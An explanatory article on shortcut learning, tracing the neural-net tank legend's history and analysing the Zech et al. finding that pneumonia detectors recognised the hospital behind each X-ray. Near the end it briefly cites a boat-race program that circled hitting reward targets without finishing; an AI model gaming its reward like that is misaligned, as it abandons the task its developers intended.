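# Tank problems in machine learning: models that predict from accidents of their data

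## What a tank problem is

A tank problem is a fault in which a machine learning model scores well because the data its makers collected contain a cue that accompanies the right answer there but has no connection to it elsewhere. The name comes from a story that may not be true and circulates in many versions, which the web essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks, and researchers trained one on photographs of woods with and without them. The network sorted a second batch of photographs without a mistake, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it on its own pictures. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

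### Basic terms

Most of these models come from supervised learning. Developers collect examples, each an input paired with the answer they want (its label). The examples might be ten thousand chest X-rays, each labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". An algorithm then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The examples it uses are the training data. Developers set aside other examples, the held-out data, to test the model on cases it wasn't trained on. With 200 photographs, they might train on 100 and test on the other 100.

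An internal test uses held-out data from the same source as the training data, as when a hospital trains a model on some of its patients and tests it on others. An external test uses data from a source that supplied no training data, such as a hospital in another city. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that a good result on held-out development data often does not carry over to the clinic, where patients, scanners and the frequency of disease may all differ. They add that new clinical images arrive without verified answers, so the failure can be hard or impossible to measure once a model is in use.

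Prevalence is the share of cases in a dataset with the condition. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, the prevalence is 5%, and a model that labels every X-ray healthy is 95% accurate. So medical studies often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With an AUC of 0.9, the sick patient gets the higher score in nine out of ten such pairs. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

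A confounder is a third factor that makes the input and the answer correlate because it is linked to both. For example, if one hospital has an old scanner and many very sick patients, grainy images will correlate with lung disease, even though the scanner causes the grain.

### The four conditions

A tank problem arises when four things hold at once:

1. A cue goes with the label in the collected data.
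2. The model can pick the cue up.
3. The held-out data share the cue.
4. The link between cue and label breaks where people use the model.

A tank problem requires a cue in the training data that is linked to the label and that the model can detect. The held-out data must contain the cue too, or the internal test would expose the fault before anyone relies on the model. The link must also fail somewhere people use the model, because otherwise the cue is a useful predictor.

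Whether a model can pick up a cue depends partly on its design. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but guessed at random when position no longer matched shape, so it had been sorting by position. A convolutional neural network, the type used in most of the medical imaging studies, applies the same pattern detectors all over an image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented sorting by position. It would not have prevented sorting by the number of white pixels, which also separated the two groups because the moons were smaller than the stars. No test on similar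 images could have distinguished that rule from one based on shape.

Held-out data usually share the cue, because developers shuffle the whole collection and then split it at random. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets comparable, but it also discards the record of how the data change from one source to another, which would show whether the link between a cue and a label is stable.

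The condition about use is the easiest to leave vague. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, analysed 65 papers and found that researchers who fault a correlation for failing to generalise rarely specify which data it should generalise to. No correlation holds in every imaginable dataset, so whether a model has a tank problem depends on where it is used. A cloud detector would work very well as a tank detector on a range where the army exercised only under cloud.

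### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have 200 photographs of woodland, 100 with a tank and 100 without. The sky is cloudy in every photograph with a tank and sunny in every photograph without one. A rule based on the visible shape of a tank classifies 80% of the photographs correctly. It gets the other 20% wrong because foliage hides the tank or a fallen trunk looks like one. The researchers train a model on 100 photographs, half of them with tanks, and hold out the other 100 for testing, with the same mix of easy and hard cases. In the field, half of the scenes contain a tank, the tanks are as hard to see as in the photographs, and the weather is independent of whether a tank is present.

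| Rule | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on held-out photographs | Accuracy in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "tank" if the sky is cloudy | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Answer "tank" if the shape of a tank is visible | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Look the photograph up among the training examples; guess if it is new | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Weather scores 20 points higher than shape on the held-out photographs, so anyone choosing between the two cues by that score would choose weather. In the field, weather would score 30 points lower than shape. A model that combined the two cues would not be much safer, because weather alone classifies all of these photographs correctly and adding shape cannot improve the result.

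The weather rule's accuracy is 50% in any climate if half the scenes contain tanks. If the sky is cloudy a fraction *c* of the time, the rule is right on *c* of the scenes with tanks and 1 − *c* of the empty ones, which averages to one half. With other proportions of tanks, the accuracy can be misleadingly high. If one scene in ten held a tank and the sky were cloudy 30% of the time, the rule would be right in 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 66% of cases. Its AUC would still be 0.5, because scenes with tanks would be no more likely to be cloudy than empty ones.

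Colored MNIST is a real dataset built on much the same plan, although its cue is imperfect. Arjovsky and colleagues devised it, and *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) uses it as a test. The digits are red or green, and the label should depend on their shape. Colour agrees with the label in roughly 80 to 90% of the images in settings like those used for training, but in only 10% of the images in the reversed test, so a rule that uses only colour does far worse there than guessing. Similarly, the weather rule in the tank example would score zero if every tank in the field stood in sunshine and every empty scene lay under cloud.

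### A real association without a stable link

Cloud and tanks do appear together in the 200 photographs, and a routine significance test that treated each photograph as independent would rule out chance. But that test would be misleading if all the photographs came from two outings, because they would then amount to only two observations of the weather. The day of the outing is the confounder, since it determined both the weather and whether tanks were present. Cloud is linked to tanks only through the schedule, so the association might not hold if the photographs were taken on a different one.

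In the collected photographs, the probability of a tank given a cloudy sky is 1, but in the field it is 0.5, the same as under any sky. The probability of a tank given a visible tank shape is 0.8 in both places. Arjovsky and colleagues base their method on finding features like the tank shape, for which the expected label given the feature is the same in every environment the data come from. In their example, cows might stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but it varies, which is a sign that it may be accidental.

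Many authors call such links "spurious", which in statistics means not causal. Bell and Wang show that a link need not be causal to be useful for prediction. The phase of the moon governs both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness and tides go together although neither affects the other. A model that forecast tides from moonlight might still do reasonably well, because the common cause is a lasting feature of nature. In the tank story, the common cause was somebody's timetable, which could change.

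Definitions also differ on how strong a spurious link can be. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label and that occurs with more than one label in the training set, as grass might appear behind both cows and camels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that this leaves out cues that match the label perfectly. The objection seems right, since weather matches the label perfectly in the invented example. A perfect match is also the worst case, because the collection then contains no sunny tank and no cloudy empty wood to contradict the weather rule.

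### Faults that resemble it

Overfitting is the problem most closely related to a tank problem. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur even in similar data. The photograph-lookup rule in the table is an example. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on held-out data from the same source, while a shortcut works on both and fails on data that differ systematically. Held-out testing was designed to catch overfitting and does so, but the weather rule passes it with a perfect score.

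Wrong labels are a different fault from a tank problem. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data and its (dis)contents* that people or automatic rules produce most labels, and that these labels may not match reality even when researchers call them "ground truth". If an annotator overlooked the best-hidden tanks and marked those photographs "no tank", training would push the model towards the same mistakes, and testing it on held-out data that also contained them would not reveal the fault. Careful relabelling would fix this, but it would not fix the tank problem in the worked example, where every label is already correct.

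A prediction can also be accurate but unfair. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool that Amazon developed from its past hiring decisions. The tool favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. If the aim was to predict whom recruiters would pick, and recruiters kept their habits, the link between gender and outcome would persist and the predictions could be accurate. The objection would then be to the harm. Bell and Wang treat harm and failure to generalise as separate reasons to reject a correlation. A model can have both faults if it relies on a cue that holds for the majority, because it will then make more errors on everyone else. Geirhos and colleagues link some unfairness to shortcuts, but not all.

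### Other names for the fault

The most common name is now shortcut learning, which the paper by Geirhos and colleagues did much to establish. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. They treat a range of failures as one phenomenon, including a pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals. An older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was reading slight changes in his questioners' faces, and he could not answer when he could not see them. Another name, "dataset bias", blames the data collection rather than the model.

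The vocabulary has not settled. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, to give only the beginning of a title from 2026, goes on to add "Group-Distributional non-robustness" to the list. The same study uses "confounder" for the cue itself, such as a watermark on an image, where a statistician would usually mean the third factor behind cue and label. Geirhos and colleagues mention the "tank legend" among the older labels, but no paper seems to use "tank problem" as a fixed term. (The "German tank problem" of statistics is unrelated: it concerns estimating how many tanks exist from the serial numbers of a few.)

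"Shortcut" is also a broader term than "tank problem". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so a model that sorts birds by background uses a pattern that any representative collection of photographs would contain. If all the waterbird pictures happened to carry one photographer's signature, a model that read the signature would be using an accident of the collection. Both models take a shortcut, but only the one that reads signatures has a tank problem in the strict sense, and its cue can disappear when someone else takes the pictures.

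## The tank story and whether it happened

People who tell the tank story rarely give a source, and those who do usually cite another retelling. Gwern Branwen, the pseudonymous essayist who wrote *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, searched for more than five years without finding a first-hand account and concluded that the story is false as usually told. The Army did have a project on recognising tanks, and a computer scientist remembered raising the question of brightness at a conference, but nobody has produced a record of a network that failed in this way.

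### The versions in print

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, probably did most to spread the story. He and his brother Stuart published it in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). Their version is set in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network that dates from the late 1950s. The army photographed a wood, first without tanks and then with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. A network trained on some of these pictures could sort the rest, but it failed on new pictures that the researchers took in the same wood. The army had photographed the tanks in sunshine and the empty wood under cloud, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The brothers used the story to argue that a network can generalise as people do only if it resembles a human brain in both its structure and the experience it learns from.

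*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, calls the tank story "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). Hubert Dreyfus retold the story that year in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He used nearly the same words but dropped "the legend of", as Jeff Kaufman noticed in his blog post *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Readers of the book would therefore take the story for history, although neither the paper nor the book cites a source.

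In 1994 Fernando Pereira posted a version of the tank story involving a defence contractor to RISKS, an online forum, and asked whether anyone knew if it had happened. The same year, Royston Goodacre and two colleagues told the story as fact in a chemistry paper and gave a BBC television programme as their source.

Fraser (1998) moved the story to the 1980s and reversed the weather, putting the tanks under cloud. In his version, the Pentagon wanted a camera on every tank to warn the crew of threats. The researchers locked half of their 200 photographs in a vault for testing, and the network failed only on a new set that the Pentagon commissioned. Fraser admitted that the story might be apocryphal but wrote that "it doesn't really matter", because the story illustrated how hard large networks are to analyse. Null and Lobur repeated the numbers in a 2003 computing textbook, with the same closing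 joke about the "proud owner" of an expensive device for detecting sunshine, but left out Fraser's doubt. They probably copied him or shared a source with him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, told the story with the cloudy tanks and the 200 photographs in 2008. He said he had seen several versions and had never found the original. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a different explanation in a 2011 video. He said someone had developed two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker and the perceptron was measuring the total light. He also told a story he could vouch for, about an Italian friend's perceptron that seemed to distinguish Bach's chorales from students' work. Minsky himself had noticed that it could do so from the notes in one corner of the page. He gave no names or date for the tank story, and said only that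 it happened at an American research institution.

Gwern collected many more versions. The table adds four of them: a 2002 lecture at Rice University, an essay by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2006), a statistics textbook by Gordon Rugg (2007) and a beginner's guide to AI by Blay Whitby (2012).

| Version | What the network had to tell apart | What it learned instead | How the fault came to light |
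|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Sunshine meant tanks | The researchers took new pictures in the same wood |
| Fraser, 1998 | Trees with and without tanks | Cloud meant tanks | The Pentagon commissioned new pictures |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks in the 1991 Gulf War | Friendly tanks had flattering photographs, enemy tanks had blurred spy shots | Unmanned tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
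| Hayles, 2006 | Real tanks and plywood cut-outs | Presence or absence of clouds | A new set showed both kinds in one landscape |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sun or grey winter skies | A demonstration to the military went wrong |
| Minsky, 2011 | Forest with and without tanks | Darkness of the film | Somebody noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | Morning or afternoon shadows | The network answered "tank" when a dune hid the whole tank |

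People garble true stories too, so these contradictions do not prove that nothing happened. The lack of an original source or firsthand account is stronger evidence against the story. Gwern points out that citations for a true story usually lead back to an obscure original, but here they stop at recent retellings such as Dreyfus's. Kaufman adds that many people would have worked on such a project, yet none has come forward to say what happened. He also rules out a 1993 set of military images from Fort Carson as the source, because the Dreyfus brothers had already published the story by then.

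The versions also differ in what kind of fault the network had. In some, as Gwern notes, the network fails on held-out photographs, which would suggest overfitting. In others, it passes that test but fails on pictures from another day or another photographer, which is a tank problem.

The tank story was probably circulating by word of mouth before 1991, when a similar story appeared in a BBC documentary series. One man told Gwern he had heard a version in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network.

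### The tank project at Philco

Kaufman first assumed that any real project would have taken place only five to ten years before 1992. He withdrew that argument in 2017, after a reader pointed him to *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964). Kanal and Randall, who worked at the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania, described a method for detecting tanks and other complex targets in aerial photographs.

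The first-level units in their system each examined a small area of the photograph and made a local decision about it. Later units weighted these decisions, added them up and output yes if the total passed a threshold. In a 1991 foreword, which Gwern quotes, Laveen Kanal explained that his group had calculated the weights statistically from sample images. They did not use the repeated trial and correction by which a perceptron learns.

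The Philco group also applied an operation called the Laplacian to the photographs before classifying them. According to an earlier Philco report that Gwern quotes, it "eliminates absolute brightness scale". In its simplest digital form, the Laplacian replaces each pixel with the sum of its four neighbours minus four times its own value. If a pixel has the value 100 and its neighbours are 100, 100, 100 and 140, the result is 440 − 400 = 40. If the whole photograph were 50 units brighter, the result would be 640 − 600, which is still 40. A network given only these results could not detect that one photograph was uniformly brighter than another.

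Gwern argues from this that the Philco system could not have made the mistake in the story. He adds that the photographs seem to show no clouds and to have been taken in similar light. His introduction states the conclusion more firmly than his discussion of the paper, where he writes only that it is unclear to him whether the system could have learned overall brightness. The Laplacian would not remove every trace of the weather. Doubling the contrast in the example would double the result to 80, and the edge of a sharp shadow would still be visible. This processing alone would therefore not have prevented the network from learning shadows, as it did in the Dreyfus brothers' version.

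Kanal remembered the project as a success. He wrote that the method worked well enough that the Army agency sponsoring it classified the final reports, although the project had been unclassified until then. The money promised to his group then went to a group working on optical methods. Kanal, one of the system's designers, was recalling this after nearly thirty years, and he gave no error rates. The Army's decision to keep the results secret suggests that it valued them, but not that the system would have worked on photographs from a new source.

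### Fredkin's question

In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story "comes from me". He said that about half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a "random net" could be trained to detect tanks in a picture. He recalled saying at the end of the talk that the picture with tanks had obviously been made on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

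Fredkin reported no test of his suggestion. Gwern reasons that Fredkin knew the field well enough to have heard of any confirmation, and would have mentioned it. Still, if Fredkin remembered correctly, he could see that the two pictures differed in lighting, so a misleading cue was present, although he could not tell whether the net had used it.

Gwern combines the two recollections into a history of the legend. He proposes that Kanal and Randall presented their work in the early 1960s and that Fredkin asked his question from the audience. In his account, nobody could answer on the spot, and people who retold the exchange turned a possible flaw into an actual one. The Army's secrecy kept the developers from correcting the rumour. The anecdote did not explain how anyone had found the fault, so later tellers had to invent an ending. Dreyfus then published the version that lasted.

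Contemporary documents confirm the Philco project, and texts from 1992 onward show how the story changed in print. The Army's secrecy and Fredkin's question each rest on one man's memory. Fredkin named no speaker, so the idea that he was listening to Kanal or Randall is conjecture. The entire chain of retelling between the meeting and the 1980s is also conjecture.

The conjecture about the speaker has some weaknesses. Fredkin remembered a trained random net, but Kanal's group designed its units statistically. He also remembered an obvious difference in lighting, which does not fit Gwern's description of the Philco photographs. The secrecy was also incomplete. In 1968, Harley, Kanal and Randall published a paper on screening aerial images, and Ashok Agrawala reprinted it in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). A 1972 survey by Kanal in the same volume cites the 1964 paper and some of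 the Philco reports.

Gwern doubts that another military project was the source, because such a project should have left reports behind and tanks do not seem to have been a major focus of early neural network research. At least one other project did leave a report, *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), which the US government declassified in 2005. It describes a program that learned from examples, which a contractor tested on tanks, aircraft, bridges and backgrounds. The program simulated CONFLEX I, a learning machine that had broken down. Officials had discussed CONFLEX and the perceptron as rival approaches in 1963, according to the declassified *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition*.

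The contractor's main concern in 1966 was whether the program still recognised a target after it was rotated or moved. Most of the experiments therefore reused the training images in new positions, so they could not have revealed whether the program relied on lighting. Philco was not the only group that could have prompted Fredkin's question, but this evidence does not show that the program had learned the weather or that Fredkin heard a talk about it.

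### How serious the problem is

Gwern also thinks a modern network is unlikely to make the same mistake from brightness alone. Developers often rescale pixel values, which can remove differences in brightness. They also train on altered copies of each picture, some darker or brighter than the original. CNNs are designed to detect edges and shapes. Developers with few images usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, where a cue that worked for one category would rarely work for the rest. A developer can also make a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most affected the output, and check that the tank is among them.

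These precautions help, but how much depends on how developers apply them. Suppose the pixels of a sunny photograph average 160 and those of a cloudy one average 100. If developers subtract each photograph's own average, both end up with an average of zero. If they subtract 130 from every photograph, which is also common, the averages become +30 and −30, and brightness separates the two as well as before. Training on altered copies protects only against the cues that developers think to alter. Random brightening, for example, would not remove shadows.

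As evidence, Gwern cites a demonstration by Henderson and Rothe (2017), in which covering the sky in a picture of a tank did not affect an image classifier's output but covering the tank's treads did. That classifier had learned from a large and varied collection, so the demonstration does not show what a network would learn if weather and tanks always went together. A direct test would be to train a pretrained network in the usual way on photographs of tanks in sunshine and empty woods under cloud, then test it with the weather swapped. If its accuracy collapsed, Gwern would be wrong about what the network would learn, although he could still be right that developers would notice the problem in time. Thomas Dietterich's insect classifier supports him on that point, since a saliency map revealed that it relied on bubbles in the photographs.

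Gwern thinks dataset bias is real but that the tank story exaggerates it. He cites an experiment by Torralba and Efros (2011), who trained a car detector on ImageNet and tested it on another dataset. Its score fell from 57% to 36%, so some of what it had learned about cars still carried over. He also argues that if the problem were serious and common, people could name many deployed systems it had made useless, instead of repeating a fifty-year-old fiction.

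A model can be unacceptable without being useless, though. The car detector lost more than a third of its score, which could be too much in a hospital. The shortage of known failures is also weak evidence where nobody checks the answers, which Castro and colleagues warned is normal for new clinical images. Gwern expects biased systems to correct themselves because their mistakes supply examples for the next round of training, but this works only if somebody identifies the mistakes. Routine external tests would be better evidence. If they often showed large losses in models that had passed internal tests, his claim that the problem is exaggerated would be hard to maintain.

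Gwern worries more about systems trained towards the wrong objective. In one of his examples, developers rewarded a program for hitting targets in a boat race, and it went round in circles hitting them without finishing. More representative data can repair a biased model, but better data would not have helped here, and a more capable program would only have collected the reward more efficiently.

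That explains why wrong objectives could be harder to fix, but it does not show that they cause more harm. Gwern says that badly chosen objectives are far more common than serious dataset bias, but he supports this with anecdotes and gives no count. Many of his examples come from games and simulations, where researchers noticed the odd behaviour before it could hurt anyone. He discounts several cases of dataset bias for much the same reason, that ordinary testing caught them. It would be fairer to compare records of harm from deployed systems, and these would count against him if they showed that faults in data collection cause more harm than faults in objectives.

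### Retelling the story as fact

Gwern thinks people should stop using the story, even as a parable. The story doesn't show how often the fault occurs, and researchers who build tools to detect the fault need real cases to test them on.

Medical writers have nevertheless presented it as history. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, published in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) wrote that it had happened to the US army "in an early AI experiment". They used it to explain what happens when a model meets data unlike its training data, and later to show that errors are hard to detect in a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Both times they cited the 1992 paper in which the Dreyfus brothers called the story a legend.

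The warning did not depend on the story. Challen and colleagues also described a system for reading eye scans that worked on images from one machine but not another, so its developers had to adjust for the difference. By then researchers had also documented pneumonia detectors that identified the hospital an X-ray came from, a medical example much closer to the tank story.

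## Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

In the tank story, a network learned to recognise the weather because the weather was correlated with the presence of tanks. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar problem in chest X-rays, where the hospital was correlated with the disease. They tested whether a network that detects pneumonia at one hospital would work at another. As far as they knew, nobody had checked this for networks that read radiology images. Their networks often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and the network with the highest score probably achieved much of it by recognising where each X-ray came from.

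### The X-rays and the network

The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of care providers in Indiana. The prevalence of pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana, so an X-ray from Mount Sinai was about 28 times as likely to be labelled as pneumonia as one from NIH.

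The patients account for some of this difference. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, and Zech and colleagues believe many of the NIH patients were too. The Mount Sinai patients were also older, with an average age of 63, compared with 47 at NIH and 50 in Indiana.

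The labels probably account for some of it as well. In Indiana, curators read the radiologists' reports and labelled the images by hand, while NIH used an automatic system. Mount Sinai had no labels, so the team labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest. They counted a report as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. In an earlier version of the paper, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), the program was tested on 122 held-out reports. It found 34 of the 41 positive reports and wrongly flagged 7 of the 81 negative ones. Since it labelled the right number of reports positive, its mistakes do not seem to have inflated the prevalence, but the looser standard may have.

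The network was a DenseNet-121, a CNN with about seven million adjustable parameters. The team chose it because CheXNet, an earlier pneumonia detector that its developers said performed at the level of radiologists, used the same design. They started from a version trained on ImageNet and shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for external testing. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and the test data, and the team stopped training when the score on a separate set of images stopped improving. Every result below comes from held-out images, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the differences between hospitals.

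### Scores at home and elsewhere

The design allowed five comparisons between an internal and an external test.

| Training data | Internal AUC | External test | External AUC | P value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | below 0.001 |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | 0.580 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | below 0.001 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | 0.273 |
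| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | 0.001 |

The external score was lower in all five comparisons and significantly lower in three. The other two comparisons were with Indiana, which had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. That is too few to show that the networks worked equally well there, although the abstract calls their performance "equivalent". The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network in Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so its true score there could have been much lower than on NIH X-rays or somewhat higher.

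A lower score at another hospital can also mean that the cases there are harder or the labels less accurate. Comparing two networks on the same images avoids this problem. On the NIH images, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.717, which was 0.085 lower than at Mount Sinai. NIH's own network scored 0.750 on those images, still 0.052 below the Mount Sinai network's score at Mount Sinai, so more than half of the drop may be due to harder cases or less accurate labels at NIH. On the Mount Sinai images, the NIH network scored only 0.055 lower than at NIH, but 0.107 lower than the Mount Sinai network. Some of that gap may come from the number of examples, since Mount Sinai had more than ten times as many positive X-rays as NIH.

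### Where the pooled network's score came from

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, far higher than either single-hospital network. But on each hospital's images separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The single-hospital networks had scored 0.802 and 0.750 on the same images, so pooling the data had barely changed how well the network ranked patients within either hospital.

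The AUC on pooled data from two hospitals can be higher than the AUC at either one, because it also counts pairs in which the sick patient comes from one hospital and the healthy patient from the other. Knowing the hospital helps to rank those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked every patient by the pneumonia prevalence at their hospital, and it had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

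Zech and colleagues did not break the pooled score down by type of pair, but their published figures are detailed enough for a reconstruction. The test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity (the share of sick patients the network flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), weighted by how many patients are sick and how many are healthy. The Mount Sinai network's accuracy at home was 0.617, with a sensitivity of 0.950 and a specificity of 0.432. If *p* is the prevalence in the test images, then

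0.617 = 0.950*p* + 0.432(1 − *p*),

which gives a *p* of about 35.7%. With a prevalence of 1.2% at NIH, the test set would contain about 2,995 positive and 5,393 negative images from Mount Sinai, and 265 positive and 21,797 negative images from NIH. Matching every positive image with every negative one produces some 88.6 million pairs.

| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Share of pairs | Share ranked correctly by hospital alone | Share ranked correctly by hospital first, then by the pooled network |
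|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.2% | 0.5 | 0.805 |
| NIH | NIH | 6.5% | 0.5 | 0.733 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.6% | 0 | 0 |
| **All pairs (AUC)** | | | **0.860** | **0.931** |

Ranking by hospital alone orders nearly three quarters of the pairs correctly. Pairs from a single hospital are ties and count as half right. The ranking is wrong for the few pairs in which the sick patient was at NIH and the healthy one at Mount Sinai. The total is 0.860, and rounding could explain the difference from the published 0.861. The last column describes a network that places every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, then ranks the patients within each hospital as well as the pooled network did. Its AUC would be 0.931, the figure Zech and colleagues reported.

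This match would be expected if the pooled network was sorting patients by hospital, but it does not prove that it was. The published scores determine only the average for pairs of patients from different hospitals, which must be about 98%. A network could also reach that average by detecting illness, if the patients with pneumonia at Mount Sinai looked much sicker than the healthy patients at NIH. They may well have, since fluid around the lungs appeared in 46% of the Mount Sinai images and 12% of the NIH images.

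The single-hospital networks give an idea of how much such differences matter, because neither could have learned that the two hospitals had different rates of pneumonia. The same arithmetic implies that the NIH network ranked about 79% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly and the Mount Sinai network about 89%. Much of the separation therefore did not depend on learning the hospitals' rates, although the Mount Sinai network might have learned to associate the look of a portable inpatient X-ray with pneumonia. Training on both hospitals raised the share of cross-hospital pairs ranked correctly to about 98% and left the ranking within each hospital almost unchanged. The simplest explanation is that the pooled network had learned which hospital had more pneumonia.

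The pooled figures would also have misled anyone planning to use the network. Zech and colleagues set each cut-off so that the network would catch 95% of the pneumonia cases, as a screening program might. On the pooled images, the network then cleared 71% of the healthy patients. With a separate cut-off for each hospital, it cleared 45% of healthy patients at Mount Sinai and only 23% at NIH. The 95% sensitivity could be misleading too. The missed 5% of pooled cases amounts to about 163 patients, and a network that ranked NIH patients low would miss mostly NIH patients. If all 163 came from NIH, the network would have missed about 60% of the cases there. The paper does not report how the missed cases were divided between the hospitals.

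### How an X-ray reveals its hospital

An image may contain a site signal, which is anything that reveals where it was taken or with what equipment. To test how strong this signal was, Zech and colleagues trained another CNN to identify the source of an X-ray. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.59%).

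Zech and colleagues then divided 100 of the NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and checked how strongly each region indicated the hospital. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough alone to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such regions. The corners were especially informative. Radiology technicians place a metal token there to mark the left or right side of the body, and the tokens differed between hospitals. But a network could identify the hospital without the token, because most of the image also indicated it. The researchers suggest that differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images could be responsible.

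Later studies found equally strong signals in other collections. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used four public sets of chest X-rays: the NIH set, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC from Boston and PadChest from Spain. They trained networks on only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of each image. A network identified the right collection 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It identified which of two pairs an image came from (MIMIC and CheXpert, or NIH and PadChest) 99.6% of the time.

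Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tried to remove the obvious clues from the same four collections. They converted the images to one file format and size, cropped them to the lungs and put black patches over the top corners, where most markers appear. Their best network still identified the source with an average F1 score of 99.3% (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). It scored 99.0% when they kept only the lungs, the heart and the nearby vessels, and 88.6% on line drawings of the organs' outlines. The outlines contain no direct trace of a scanner's texture or a file's compression, so they must differ because of the patients, how staff positioned them, or how the outlining software handled each collection.

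A network might also pick up a site signal within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards and the emergency department, and a CNN told the two apart without error in 5,805 inpatient and 449 emergency images. Zech and colleagues found the reason only when they looked through the images afterwards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed and distinctive text added. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so a detector built for this one hospital could have used the machine as a cue. Such a cue might even work at other hospitals, since very sick patients often need portable X-rays. Zech and colleagues point out that a detector relying on it could then pass external tests but have little clinical value, as could one that detected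 a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it.

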